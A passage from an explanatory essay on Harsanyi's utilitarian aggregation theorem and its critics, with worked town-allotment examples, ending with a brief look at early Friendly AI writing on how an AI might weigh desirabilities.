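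Sen replied that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test what the standards of rationality are. A mayor who tosses the coin hasn't been careless. Independence might also suit personal choices better than social ones. When Ana gambles for herself and the coin lands heads, what she would have got on tails no longer matters to anybody. But when the mayor tosses a coin for the allotment and Ben loses, it may still matter to Ben that he had a chance. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one present and two children and prefers drawing lots to choosing which child gets it. He thought her preference rationally defensible, although expected utility theory can't account for it.

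But once such a mother has drawn the first child's name, she again has to choose between giving that child the present and drawing lots for it. If she prefers drawing lots, it seems that she should draw again, and she would never hand over the present. She can stop by pointing out that the other child has already had a chance. But then her ranking of the options in front of her depends on gambles that are already over, which the axioms do not allow.

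Harsanyi also replied that Diamond's example starts too late. Before Ana and Ben compete for an allotment, a "great lottery of life" determines which person each of us turns out to be. If we imagine having an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, as in the impartial observer argument, then giving the allotment to Ana outright already offers us an even chance of it, and a coin toss adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato consider this reply deeper than the appeal to rationality, but it also seems to excuse too much. A town could defend reserving all its allotments for one family by saying that everyone had the same chance of being born into that family. Mongin and Pivato also mention a 2010 argument by the economist Simon Grant and three colleagues that gambles over who one is and gambles over what happens need not obey the same axioms.

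Another way to save independence is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ana gets the allotment after a fair toss" could be a different outcome from "Ana gets the allotment", and a better one. If the loser minds less after a fair toss and has a utility of 0.1 instead of 0, the toss totals 1.1 against 1 for X, and a weighted sum recommends it. But if neither Ana nor Ben cares how the mayor reached his decision, both are indifferent between the two outcomes, and a mayor who still prefers the one with the toss violates Pareto indifference. A mayor who values fair procedures for their own sake must therefore give up either independence or Pareto indifference. *Social welfare functions and fairness* attributes the conflict to Harsanyi's decision to treat all the options as gambles. On this view, the coin toss is a procedure for allocating something and only looks like a gamble among outcomes.

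### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Diamond's mayor wants Ana and Ben to have equal chances, but an egalitarian may care more about how people end up. Mongin and Pivato use an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico to show that these concerns can conflict. A town can give Ana a utility of 3 and Ben a utility of 1 for certain, or it can toss a coin to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The toss gives them the same expected utility, 2, but makes the result more unequal whichever way the coin lands. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two options because the total is always 4.

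Harsanyi argued that people who think a sum is not egalitarian enough should reject his Pareto condition and leave the axioms of rationality alone. He added that this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian considerations. Milder egalitarians can then choose a gamble that everyone involved likes less, as the group that looked only at the lower utility did. In another example, with numbers from Mongin and Pivato, a coin decides which of Ana and Ben gets a utility of 81 and which gets 9. In a second gamble, it decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Sen had suggested that social welfare might be a nonlinear function of people's utilities, and a simple function of this kind adds their square roots. However the coin lands, this function gives the first gamble 9 + 3 = 12 and the second 8 + 5 = 13, so a group that uses it chooses the second. Yet Ana and Ben both prefer the first, which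 gives each of them an expected utility of 45 instead of 44.5.

Harsanyi's advice does not help Diamond, because a mayor who drops the Pareto condition but keeps independence is still indifferent between X and the toss. Diamond's objection therefore counts against the theorem for anyone who shares his intuition, and Harsanyi never showed that the intuition is mistaken. However, the objection does not show that summing utilities is wrong when no gambles are involved.

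### When utility is the square root of well-being

Sen's other objection applies even if the group and its members satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, in the same units for Ana and Ben, and that both are cautious about risking it. Each has a vNM utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Ana is then indifferent between a well-being of 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or 0, because both have an expected utility of 5. The town has to choose between two policies.

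| Policy | Ana's well-being | Ben's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

A group that adds up vNM utilities with equal weights chooses the equal policy, whereas Bentham would have chosen the unequal one. The group satisfies the vNM axioms and strong Pareto, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to it. But it isn't utilitarian, because it counts a gain in well-being for more when the person who receives it is badly off. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 25 adds 5 to the group's total, as does raising it from 25 to 100. Philosophers call this way of ranking outcomes prioritarian.

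Different weights wouldn't make the group utilitarian. The group would prefer the unequal policy only if Ben's weight were more than one and a half times Ana's, since ten times his weight has to exceed six times the sum of both weights. But a utilitarian also prefers the reverse policy, under which Ana has 100 and Ben has 0, to 36 each. The group would share that preference only if Ana's weight were more than one and a half times Ben's. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions.

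When the town can gamble, the utilitarian faces the same problem as in the choice between the pool and a coin toss. He would rather toss a coin for who gets 100 and who gets 0 than give Ana and Ben 36 each, although they both prefer the 36. If vNM utility and well-being really differ in this way, nobody can be a utilitarian and also follow people's unanimous preferences about gambles. A critic may count this against utilitarianism. An admirer of Harsanyi may instead wonder whether a scale can measure people's well-being if they all turn down, for their own good, gambles with a higher average on that scale.

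The square-root example is invented, so it shows that vNM utility may differ from well-being, but not that it does. Mongin and Pivato separate these claims, point out that the second is factual and would need its own evidence, and find it unclear whether Sen made it. In a 1977 passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015), Sen wrote only that there is "no obligation to talk about (VNM) values only" when we discuss individual welfare. Elsewhere in his 1977 paper he said more bluntly that Harsanyi's theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity. Whether vNM utility does differ from well-being or only may, Harsanyi has to explain why the numbers that describe how people gamble also measure how well their lives go before he can conclude that a group should maximise total well-being.

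### A representation theorem

In 1986 Sen called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem". A representation theorem shows that a function of a certain form can describe any ranking that satisfies certain conditions. The vNM theorem is an example. It doesn't imply that Ana consults a utility function, or that anything in her life increases by 0.7 when the town builds a pool.

Sen thought Harsanyi had drawn an unjustified conclusion from the fact that a ranking can be represented by a sum. Ranking rectangles by area gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms of their length and width, but that doesn't show that area is really a sum or that logarithms are the true measure of a rectangle's sides. The utilitarians believed that each person has some amount of well-being, which we could in principle find out without knowing how anyone gambles, and that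 the best outcome has the largest total. Harsanyi's theorem starts with rankings of gambles and describes one ranking in terms of the others. Sen complained that there is "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum turns out to be social welfare. He was discussing the impartial observer argument, but Fleurbaey and Mongin note that his remark applies equally to the aggregation theorem.

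Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, examined the dispute in detail and stated the charge more formally. The vNM axioms concern only the order in which a person ranks lotteries. Any function that ranks the lotteries in the same order represents the person's preferences, and expected utility is only one such function. Squaring Ana's number for each building before taking expected values can give the wrong order, as with the 60 per cent gamble and the pool, but squaring or cubing the expected values themselves can't change the order, as long as the numbers aren't negative.

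Because of this freedom, vNM utilities do not by themselves show how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Mongin and Pivato consider a person choosing between 500 dollars for certain and an even chance of 1,000 dollars or nothing. Suppose she chooses the certain sum, and her vNM utilities for 0, 500 and 1,000 dollars are 0, 0.6 and 1. The first 500 dollars then adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4. If we cube the expected utility of every lottery, the three sums get 0, 0.216 and 1, so the first 500 dollars adds 0.216 and the second adds 0.784. The certain sum still beats the gamble, by 0.216 to 0.125, and every other pair of lotteries also keeps its order. We can therefore infer from 0.6 being greater than 0.4 only that she prefers the certain sum to the gamble. This is evidence of her attitude to risk, but not of how much more she likes one amount than another.

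Weymark's point is that the same freedom applies to the group. Consider two lotteries, one of which gives Ana and Ben expected utilities of 1 and 2, and another which gives them 2 and 2. A group with equal weights adds these numbers and gets 3 and 4. Now replace each person's expected utility, and the group's, by 2 raised to that power. Ana's numbers become 2 and 4, Ben's are 4 and 4, and the group's are 8 and 16. The group's numbers are now the products of the individuals' numbers, 2 × 4 and 4 × 4. The group ranks every lottery as before, and so do Ana and Ben, but a formula that was a sum has become a product. In general, if v₁ to vₙ are any functions that represent the individuals' rankings, the group's ranking has the form

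V = g(h₁(v₁) + h₂(v₂) + … + hₙ(vₙ)),

where g and the h's are increasing functions. The formula reduces to a weighted sum if we use vNM functions, but nothing in the axioms obliges us to use them. Weymark therefore held that "no significance should be attached to the linearity or non-linearity" of the group's function. d'Aspremont and Mongin, who are more sympathetic to Harsanyi, concede that other functions can represent a person's attitude to risk as well as vNM functions do.

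However people's utilities are scaled, a group that maximizes their sum ranks two lotteries that are equally good for Cara by considering only Ana and Ben. The ranking is the same whether Cara is well off or badly off in both. A group that cared about the gap between its richest and poorest members would violate this condition, because Cara's position would affect how it compared Ana's and Ben's. Mongin and Pivato would regard the condition as a major insight into the structure of social welfare if the utilities measured welfare. But prioritarians accept it too, and the group that added the square roots of people's well-being satisfied it while still choosing 36 each.

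Sen's and Weymark's objections differ. Sen allowed that well-being may have a scale of its own, in which case Harsanyi might have added up the wrong quantity. Weymark's objection holds even if there is no such scale, because then adding is only one of several equally good ways to describe the group's ranking. A successful reply must therefore explain both why well-being has a scale and why gambles reveal it. Harsanyi doesn't seem to have attempted this. In 1994 Mongin knew of no answer, from Harsanyi or anyone sympathetic to him, to Sen's claim that utilitarianism still needed an axiomatic derivation. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome calls the objection about well-being "the standard objection", and Greaves describes it as the dominant view in the literature.

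### Equal weights and the choice of unit

Even if Harsanyi could answer all this, and each person's vNM utility did measure that person's well-being, we would still have to measure Ana's and Ben's well-being in the same unit before we could tell whether the mayor counts them equally.

The mayor from Harsanyi's proof ranks lotteries by 2A + B, where A and B are Ana's and Ben's utilities, ignoring the constant. If we multiply Ana's function by ten, it represents her preferences just as well. If we also divide her weight by ten, the mayor's formula becomes 0.2 × (10A) + B, which gives every lottery the same number as before, so his choices don't change. But somebody who looked only at the weights, 0.2 and 1, would think he had begun to favour Ben. If we had instead doubled Ana's function and halved her weight, both weights would be 1 and the mayor would look impartial.

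If a mayor's weights are all positive, we can make them equal by rescaling people's utility functions. A mayor who gives Ana a weight of 1,000 and Ben a weight of 1 would sacrifice almost anything of Ben's for the smallest benefit to Ana, but multiplying Ana's function by 1,000 makes the weights equal. Requiring equal weights therefore rules out none of these mayors until we have a common unit of utility. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi in his later work got from a weighted sum to an equal one by choosing everyone's vNM functions so that the weights came out equal. They object that none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this choice, and they prefer his 1955 view that different observers would arrive at different weightings.

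Harsanyi's main answer was to derive the unit from comparisons between people. In his 1977 essay he wrote of "conversion ratios" between individuals' utilities. If Ana gains twice as much from the library as Ben does from the car park, her function in a common unit is 2A and his is B. A mayor who uses 2A + B counts them equally, while one who uses A + B counts Ana half as much as Ben. Harsanyi expected people who agreed about everyone's utility functions and the ratios to agree about social welfare, but he acknowledged that they might disagree about the functions and ratios.

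This answer makes sense of equal weights, but the ratios do not come from the theorem. Someone who already knows them and believes that equal gains matter equally has little need of the theorem to find the weights. The theorem does give her a reason to add people's utilities rather than combine them in some other way, but the square-root example casts doubt on that reason unless the ratios are between amounts of well-being. Weymark puts quotation marks around "weighted utilitarian" when he applies the phrase to the rules that Harsanyi derived.

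### One fixed set of preferences

The theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time, so it implies nothing about how the mayor would rank the options if Ana or Ben wanted something else. Arrow had looked for a rule that would work for every combination of individual rankings. Harsanyi, as Mongin explains, followed the older approach of Bergson and Samuelson, who took people's preferences as given.

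Suppose Ana's and Ben's original 0-to-1 scales share a common unit. One mayor counts Ana three times as much as Ben because she is his friend. Another counts whoever likes the library best three times as much as the other resident because he approves of reading. The mayors score the three buildings as follows.

| Mayor's rule | Building | Original tastes | After Ana and Ben exchange tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
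| Ana counts triple | Library | 3 | 1 |
| | Pool | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| | Car park | 1 | 3 |
| Whoever likes the library best counts triple | Library | 3 | 3 |
| | Pool | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| | Car park | 1 | 1 |

With the original tastes, the two mayors agree about everything, including every lottery, so the theorem gives both of them weights of 3 and 1. We can't tell that one is biased towards a person and the other towards a taste until we ask what they would do if Ana and Ben exchanged tastes, and the theorem doesn't cover that question. Applied after the exchange, it would give the first mayor weights of 3 and 1 and the second weights of 1 and 3.

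Utilitarians would reject both mayors. Requiring the group's ranking to stay the same when two people exchange tastes excludes the mayor who favours his friend, but not the one who favours readers. To exclude him too, the weights must not depend on what people want. Sen asked for such a derivation in 1986, with weights determined "independently of the utility functions to be aggregated" and, in particular, all equal to 1. Neither requirement has any meaning for a single set of preferences. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social choice theory in the case of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, published a version of the theorem in which the individuals' utility functions can vary, but they had to add a strong condition on how the group's ranking responds to those changes.

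A mayor who chooses only once might fairly answer that he has to plan for the residents he has and can ignore imaginary exchanges of tastes. But people change their minds and new residents move in, and each time the mayor can adopt entirely new weights without violating any of Harsanyi's conditions. If Ben came to like the library as much as Ana does, his preferences could then count three times as much as they did before.

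## Replies to Sen and Weymark, and attempts to fix the weights, from 1991

Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian only if vNM utility measures well-being and the sum counts everyone's well-being equally. Since 1991, economists and philosophers have tried to establish these two conditions, usually one at a time. John Broome has done the most to answer the objection that vNM utility may not measure well-being. Mongin quotes his 1987 remark that "It would be remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory." Broome thought that Harsanyi's theorem does not do so, but that it can help us understand utilitarianism.

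### Measuring a benefit by what it outweighs

Broome gave his fullest account in *Weighing Goods* (1991), where he reads the theorem as being about goodness instead of preference. Ana's ranking of lotteries records which are better for her, and the mayor's records which are better overall. Strong Pareto connects the two. This reading excludes preferences that have nothing to do with a person's own life, such as the distaste for heathenism in Arrow's example. It does not yet answer Sen, because a ranking of what is better for Ana still only orders lotteries.

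Broome takes the size of a benefit to be how much it counts when we weigh it against others. In a 2008 passage that Greaves quotes, he accepts that utilitarians need a concept of how much better one thing is than another, and doubts that intuition provides a clear one. But we do weigh benefits against each other, for example when we judge gambles. The pool for certain is exactly as good for Ana as a 70 per cent chance of the library and a 30 per cent chance of the car park. If she gives up the pool for this gamble, she has a 70 per cent chance of gaining the difference between pool and library, and a 30 per cent chance of losing the difference between pool and car park. These balance, so the loss must be 7/3 times as large as the gain. Her vNM utilities of 1 for the library, 0.7 for the pool and 0 for the car park give the same ratio, 0.7 to 0.3. On Broome's view, this ratio is how much the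 loss counts against the gain, not evidence of some further quantity.

The theorem adds that if the mayor satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, he doesn't need a different scale to weigh Ana's benefits against Ben's. In the town where everyone's vNM utility is the square root of well-being, a rise from 0 to 25 counts exactly as much as a rise from 25 to 100 when Ana gambles on her own behalf. The two rises also count equally when the mayor compares either with a benefit to Ben. Anyone who insists that the second rise is really three times as large has to explain why the extra size matters, since it makes no difference to what Ana or the mayor should choose.

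A critic can reply that whether two benefits balance doesn't depend only on their size. For a prioritarian, a smaller benefit may balance a larger one if it goes to someone worse off. Ana may also be right to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing, even if the gamble offers more well-being on average. But this critic has to accept that Ana's caution about her own life and the mayor's concern for the badly off follow exactly the same curve, here the square root. The Pareto principle requires them to match, and the match is easier to explain if there is only one quantity.

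### Averages and other arithmetic

Broome also claimed that Sen and Weymark had missed a feature of vNM theory. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2004) sets out the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described a ranking of lotteries, but they also used an operation that combines two lotteries into a third, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between them.

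If we can only see which of two rods is longer, we can assign them any numbers in the right order. If we can also lay rods end to end, and we require the number for the combined rod to be the sum of the two rods' numbers, we can choose only the unit. Similarly, if the number for a coin toss has to be the average of the numbers for its two prizes, only vNM functions qualify, and we can no longer cube Ana's expected utilities.

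Weymark replies that his and Sen's criticism still applies to this fuller description. If we replace each of Ana's utilities u with 2^u, the car park goes from 0 to 1, the library from 1 to 2, and a coin toss between them from 0.5 to about 1.41, the square root of 1 × 2. For every coin toss, the new number is the square root of the product of the two prizes' numbers, rather than their average. These numbers also fit both the ranking and the combining operation, and the operation itself gives us no reason to prefer averages.

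In the 2005 version, also called *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark attributes the proposal to both Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. He grants that they are right about the neglected feature, but denies that it gives a "normatively compelling justification" for cardinal utility. He finds that another of Broome's proposals relies on a strength-of-preference relation, which the vNM axioms do not contain. Broome can still say that averaging is the right calculation because gains and losses in a gamble are amounts of good, which we weigh by their probabilities. That is a claim about what "how much better" means, and measurement theory can't show whether it is true.

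Another defense of Harsanyi starts from an account of what well-being is, independent of people's actual preferences. According to Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Weymark suggested this defense in 1991 and Risse developed a version at greater length in 2002. Risse's version uses idealized desires. Suppose that Ana's life goes better the more it satisfies the desires she would have under ideal conditions, and that these desires obey the vNM axioms. The defender must also claim that her idealized vNM utility measures how strongly she would desire each outcome. Idealization corrects her mistakes, such as a belief that the pool will have warm water when it won't, but it need not make her less cautious. If a perfectly informed Ana still chooses the pool over a coin toss between the library and the car park, a critic can ask, as before, whether the pool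 is worth more than half as much as the library to her or whether she just dislikes the risk.

### A utilitarian who begins without gambles

The quickest way to connect gambles with well-being is to add an axiom that does so. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe one that Mongin worked out in 2002. It supposes that Ana can compare differences, for example by judging whether going from the car park to the pool is a bigger improvement than going from the pool to the library. The axiom requires her to prefer the pool to a coin toss between the car park and the library exactly when it is. This makes vNM utility a measure of well-being, but Sen doubted what the axiom assumes. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the argument question-begging, and add that most economists think of preference as something choice reveals, which gives only a ranking.

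Fleurbaey and Mongin's own argument starts from Sen's complaint that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility. They imagine an old-school utilitarian, like Bentham, who has never thought about risk. She measures Ana's and Ben's well-being under each riskless option in a common unit and ranks the options by the total. They assume that her numbers for each person rank the riskless options as that person's preferences do, but not that the numbers have anything to do with gambling. They also assume that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi imposed these conditions on everyone who makes judgments about social welfare, so he could hardly exempt a utilitarian.

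It follows that Ana's well-being numbers are vNM utilities. By the aggregation theorem, the utilitarian's vNM utility for an outcome is the sum of a contribution from Ana and a contribution from Ben. It also depends only on total well-being, since she ranks riskless options by the total. Suppose Ana's well-being rises from 20 to 30. If Ben is at 30, the total goes from 50 to 60, and if he is at 130, it goes from 150 to 160. Ana's contribution rises by the same amount in both cases and Ben's doesn't change, so the utilitarian's utility must rise by as much between totals of 50 and 60 as between 150 and 160. The same reasoning works for other totals and steps of any size, so the utilitarian's utility rises at a constant rate with the total, and each person's contribution rises at that rate with his or her well-being. Ana's contribution is her vNM utility times a weight, so her vNM utility is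 a multiple of her well-being plus a constant, and it can't be the square root of her well-being.

The aggregation theorem then implies that anyone else who satisfies the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, whether or not she is already a utilitarian, must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the same well-being numbers. The proof needs options that vary Ana's and Ben's well-being separately. Such options exist if people consume private goods and can throw some away. If all the goods are public, like whatever the town builds on its plot, people's preferences have to differ enough, and no two people can be exactly alike. Fleurbaey and Mongin also prove a more general version in which some people may resemble others, but there the weights need not be unique and may be negative.

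Since vNM utility differs from well-being in the square-root town, one of the assumptions must fail there. A utilitarian there who maximises expected total well-being satisfies the vNM axioms but violates Pareto indifference, because she ignores Ana's and Ben's caution about gambles.

Fleurbaey and Mongin see only two ways to escape their conclusion. One is to say that the vNM and Pareto conditions are irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, but they know of no utilitarian who would defend that. The other, which they take much more seriously, is to reject one of the conditions on its merits. Diamond did this with independence, and Fleurbaey did it in 2010 when he questioned the Pareto principle under risk. A utilitarian in the square-root town has a good reason to reject Pareto indifference. If Ana's caution lowers her well-being on average, a utilitarian who cares about well-being has no obvious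 duty to respect it, and Bentham's principle doesn't impose one. So a critic can accept the proof and conclude that classical utilitarians should sometimes override people's unanimous attitudes to risk.

### Did well-being have a scale before 1944?

Greaves rejects a premise that Fleurbaey and Mongin share with Sen, that well-being has a definite scale of its own with which vNM utility may or may not agree. She argues that the word "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, and that the numbers Fleurbaey and Mongin give their utilitarian are "uninterpreted mathematics".

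She starts from an exchange in which Harsanyi seemed unable to see what Sen meant. Harsanyi said that if we judge policies by people's vNM utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare, we carry out a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers stand for, if they aren't vNM numbers. The other replies that they reflect his own views of people's welfare, reached by introspection.

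Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a term has a definite meaning only if it comes with a procedure for measuring what it refers to. Sen seems to have thought that an intuitive grasp of the concept was enough to make a term meaningful. Greaves rejects both standards. Physicists can't measure mass without using other theoretical concepts such as force, yet "mass" is meaningful. And someone who asks whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a made-up word, can't give the question a meaning by claiming to know the answer through introspection.

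Between these extremes, a word's meaning can be definite enough to settle some questions but not others. Greaves imagines a team storing cubic packages in a room with several doorways. Somebody asks whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. Everyone knows which packages are bigger, but the question has no answer until the team decides whether "twice as big" means twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume.

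Greaves's scientific example, following the philosopher Hartry Field, is "mass". Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity and that an object's mass doesn't depend on its velocity. No quantity in special relativity fits both claims, though relativistic mass fits the first and rest mass fits the second. A modern author who defines "mass" as rest mass is making an old word precise rather than reporting what Newtonians meant. This redefinition is legitimate as long as it doesn't contradict anything that was definitely true in the old sense. Greaves thinks Harsanyi did the same with "well-being". Its existing meaning determined which of two lives was better for a person, but not which of several scales measured how much better. Harsanyi chose the vNM scale and then showed that, given his other assumptions, weighted utilitarianism is true on that scale.

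Any increasing function of vNM utility that isn't a straight line provides a rival scale. It is much harder to define one without mentioning gambles, and Greaves knows of only three attempts. One assumes that well-being is happiness, with finitely many degrees between any two levels, and counts the steps. Another relies on the idea that happiness may have a physical basis with its own scale, such as how many neurons of a certain type fire each second. The third treats the value of a life as a sum of separate contributions from things like health, housing and education, and the sum would fix a scale much as gambles do. But housing and health don't seem to contribute separately, since a flat up four flights of stairs is worse for someone who can't climb them. The problem with counting steps is that there might be many more steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones,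 even when the change matters equally to the person.

A scale derived from gambles at least reflects how much a change matters. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" either always referred to something that vNM utility measures or was indeterminate between that and other quantities. Both possibilities favor Harsanyi. She adds that if the word referred to a quantity with some other scale, his theorem, given its assumptions, would prove weighted utilitarianism false. The square-root town is such a case, because the mayor there adds up something other than well-being.

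Critics can deny that usage was this open. Greaves herself treats it as a platitude that a hundred dollars benefits a person more when they are desperately poor than when they are comfortably off, and she uses it to show that well-being is more than a ranking. The more such platitudes there are, the fewer scales of well-being fit them all.

A further difficulty affects both Greaves and Broome. They start from a ranking of gambles by how good they are for Ana, whatever she would choose. But we usually judge whether a gamble is good for her by asking how large the possible gains and losses are. If that is how we know, we need the sizes before we can construct the ranking. Greaves and Broome have to say that we can judge gambles directly and learn the sizes from those judgments. If they are right, a prioritarian and a utilitarian who rank every lottery the same way do not really disagree, because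 the sum of the square roots on one scale of well-being is the total on another. On this point, a critic could then dispute only Harsanyi's axioms.

### The same weights for every set of utilities

Greaves accepts that even on her reading, Harsanyi's theorems establish only weighted utilitarianism. The aggregation theorem considers only one set of preferences, which is not enough to fix the weights.

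In 1994 Mongin proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for many lists of utility functions. He used a framework of Sen's in which a rule takes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and returns a ranking of lotteries. The functions can be any vNM functions, and each ranking must satisfy the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Mongin added a counterpart of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. If there are at least three options, none of which is a lottery over the others, the rule must use the same weights for every list. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive.

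The proof first shows that the rule depends only on the utility numbers. Suppose Ana and Ben get utilities (1, 0) from the library on one list and from a museum on another. Mongin constructs a third list on which both buildings give (1, 0). Pareto indifference makes them equally good there, and the condition on pairs carries this over to the original lists, so the rule has to treat the museum on one list as it treats the library on the other. The rule therefore amounts to a single ranking of points on a plane, and applying Harsanyi's argument to that ranking covers every list.

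This rules out the mayor who counts whoever likes the library best three times as much as the other resident. With the original tastes, he counts Ana triple, and the pool beats the car park by 2.7 to 1. If Ana's utility for the library drops to 0.2 and Ben's rises to 0.9, and nothing else changes, he counts Ben triple, and the car park beats the pool by 3 to 2.5. His ranking of the pool and the car park has reversed only because the residents changed their minds about the library. The mayor who always counts his friend Ana triple never does this, and his weights of 3 and 1 satisfy all of Mongin's conditions. So Mongin met Sen's demand for weights that do not depend on the utility functions, though the weights could still be unequal.

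The key condition is controversial. It lets the mayor use only people's numbers for the two options he is comparing, so he can't consider whether the pool is Ben's favourite or his third choice.

### Treating people alike

We can exclude the mayor who favours his friend by requiring anonymity, the condition that the result is equally good if two people exchange their utilities. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that the weights are then equal. They keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the vNM functions that represent them, so Ana's function may be A, 10A + 3, or any other that represents her preferences. They replace Pareto indifference with a stronger condition, which they call relative neutrality. Under this condition, the ranking of two options may depend only on the numbers that people's functions assign to them, and not on what the options are or which functions assigned the numbers.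 They also assume enough variety for any three sets of numbers to occur.

For two people, anonymity implies that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good. By independence, we can multiply both sides of a comparison by the same positive number, or add the same pair to both, without affecting the result. So moving any amount of utility from one person to the other makes no difference. The pool, at (0.7, 0.6), is therefore as good as (1.3, 0), and the car park, at (0, 1), is as good as (1, 0). By strong Pareto, (1.3, 0) is better than (1, 0), so the mayor must prefer the pool to the car park. The same reasoning shows that, of any two options, the one with the larger total is better.

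This argument implies that we should add the numbers with equal weights, but it doesn't determine which numbers to use. Anonymity counts people equally only after somebody has decided which of Ana's and Ben's functions share a unit. d'Aspremont and Mongin say that Harsanyi's theorem in this form performs "no worse and no better", ethically, than other axiomatic derivations of utilitarianism. They trace its ethical content to three assumptions: that only vNM functions may represent people's preferences, that only people's numbers matter, and that the mayor's ranking satisfies independence.

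To avoid the problem of units, we could require the mayor to ignore them. His ranking would then have to stay the same whichever vNM function we used for Ana. Under Mongin's theorem his weights are fixed, say at 3 and 1, so multiplying Ana's function by ten has the same effect as changing the weights to 30 and 1. That changes his ranking of some lotteries unless one of the weights is zero. So at most one person can have a nonzero weight, and if the mayor respects weak Pareto, that person is a dictator. Using vNM utilities instead of plain rankings therefore doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless we compare people's utilities or give up one of the other conditions.

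McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, assume a single ranking of lotteries over lives that is the same for everybody. This ranking already determines whether Ana's life with the library is better than Ben's with the car park. Harsanyi's function V, which covered any person in any situation, allowed the same comparisons. If the shared ranking and the mayor's both satisfy the vNM axioms, and the mayor's also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, he must rank by the expected sum of people's utilities. No choice of units remains, because everyone has the same utility function. But this approach requires a complete ranking of lives across people with different tastes, which Robbins thought no evidence could supply.

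### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism sets the units of utility by giving each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0, then adds the utilities with equal weights. The pool has the highest total in the town under this rule.

The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived the rule from axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). The rule uses only people's preferences among lotteries, so nobody has to compare Ana's gains with Ben's, and it treats people alike. Under these conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives would lead to a dictator, so Dhillon and Mertens weakened it. Their version requires the ranking of the other options to stay the same when we add or remove a redundant option, meaning one that everybody finds exactly as good as the same lottery over the rest. The playground is redundant because Ana and Ben both find it exactly as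 good as a coin toss between the library and the car park. Adding it doesn't change anyone's best or worst option, so relative utilitarianism ranks the other buildings as before.

Adding an option that isn't redundant can change the winner even if nobody would choose that option. Suppose the council adds an incinerator to the list. Ben finds it exactly as bad as the library. Ana dreads it, and it scores −9 on her old scale, where the car park is 0 and the library is 1. Her range is now ten times as wide, so her numbers for the other three buildings move close together.

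| | Ana before | Ben before | Sum before | Ana after | Ben after | Sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 1.57 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Incinerator | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car park now ranks above the pool, although neither resident has changed any preference among the first three buildings and both put the incinerator last or equal last. Ana has lost most of her influence over the rest of the decision because she dreads the incinerator.

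When there are only two options, relative utilitarianism is the same as majority voting, because everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. If 51 residents slightly prefer a car park and 49 badly need a clinic, the town builds the car park.

We could keep the incinerator from changing the result by measuring each person's range over every imaginable outcome, instead of over the options open to the town (the feasible set). But then the ends of everyone's scale would be things like a slow death and a long, happy life, and the difference between a library and a car park would be a tiny fraction of the range. Ana's influence over how the plot is used would depend on how much she fears a slow death compared with how much she wants somewhere to study.

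Fleurbaey and Mongin mention rules by Edi Karni and Uzi Segal that also use normalisations to set the weights. Peitler and Schlag let the ranking depend on a context, which specifies which options on the menu matter and which preferences about options off the menu matter. Once the context is fixed, their axioms allow only one way of combining people's preferences. Anyone applying such a rule to the town must still decide whether the context includes the incinerator, and that decision can determine whether the town gets a pool or a car park.

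## Friendly AI writing before 2013

Economists had argued about Harsanyi's theorem for decades before writers on Friendly AI took up the question of how one agent should act for many people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did the most to define the subject, set out his ideas in two long works, in 2001 and 2004. Neither work cites Harsanyi or proposes that an AI should add up people's utilities.

### Superposing humanity's preferences

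In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for building systems whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, even after the systems have become far more intelligent than we are. The AI he described gives events a numerical desirability and calculates with these numbers much as a vNM agent calculates with utilities. If doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, the AI does A, and an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A gets 83 per cent of the difference, or 12.29. He wrote that the human mind, by contrast, has only qualitative "feels" for how likely or desirable something is.

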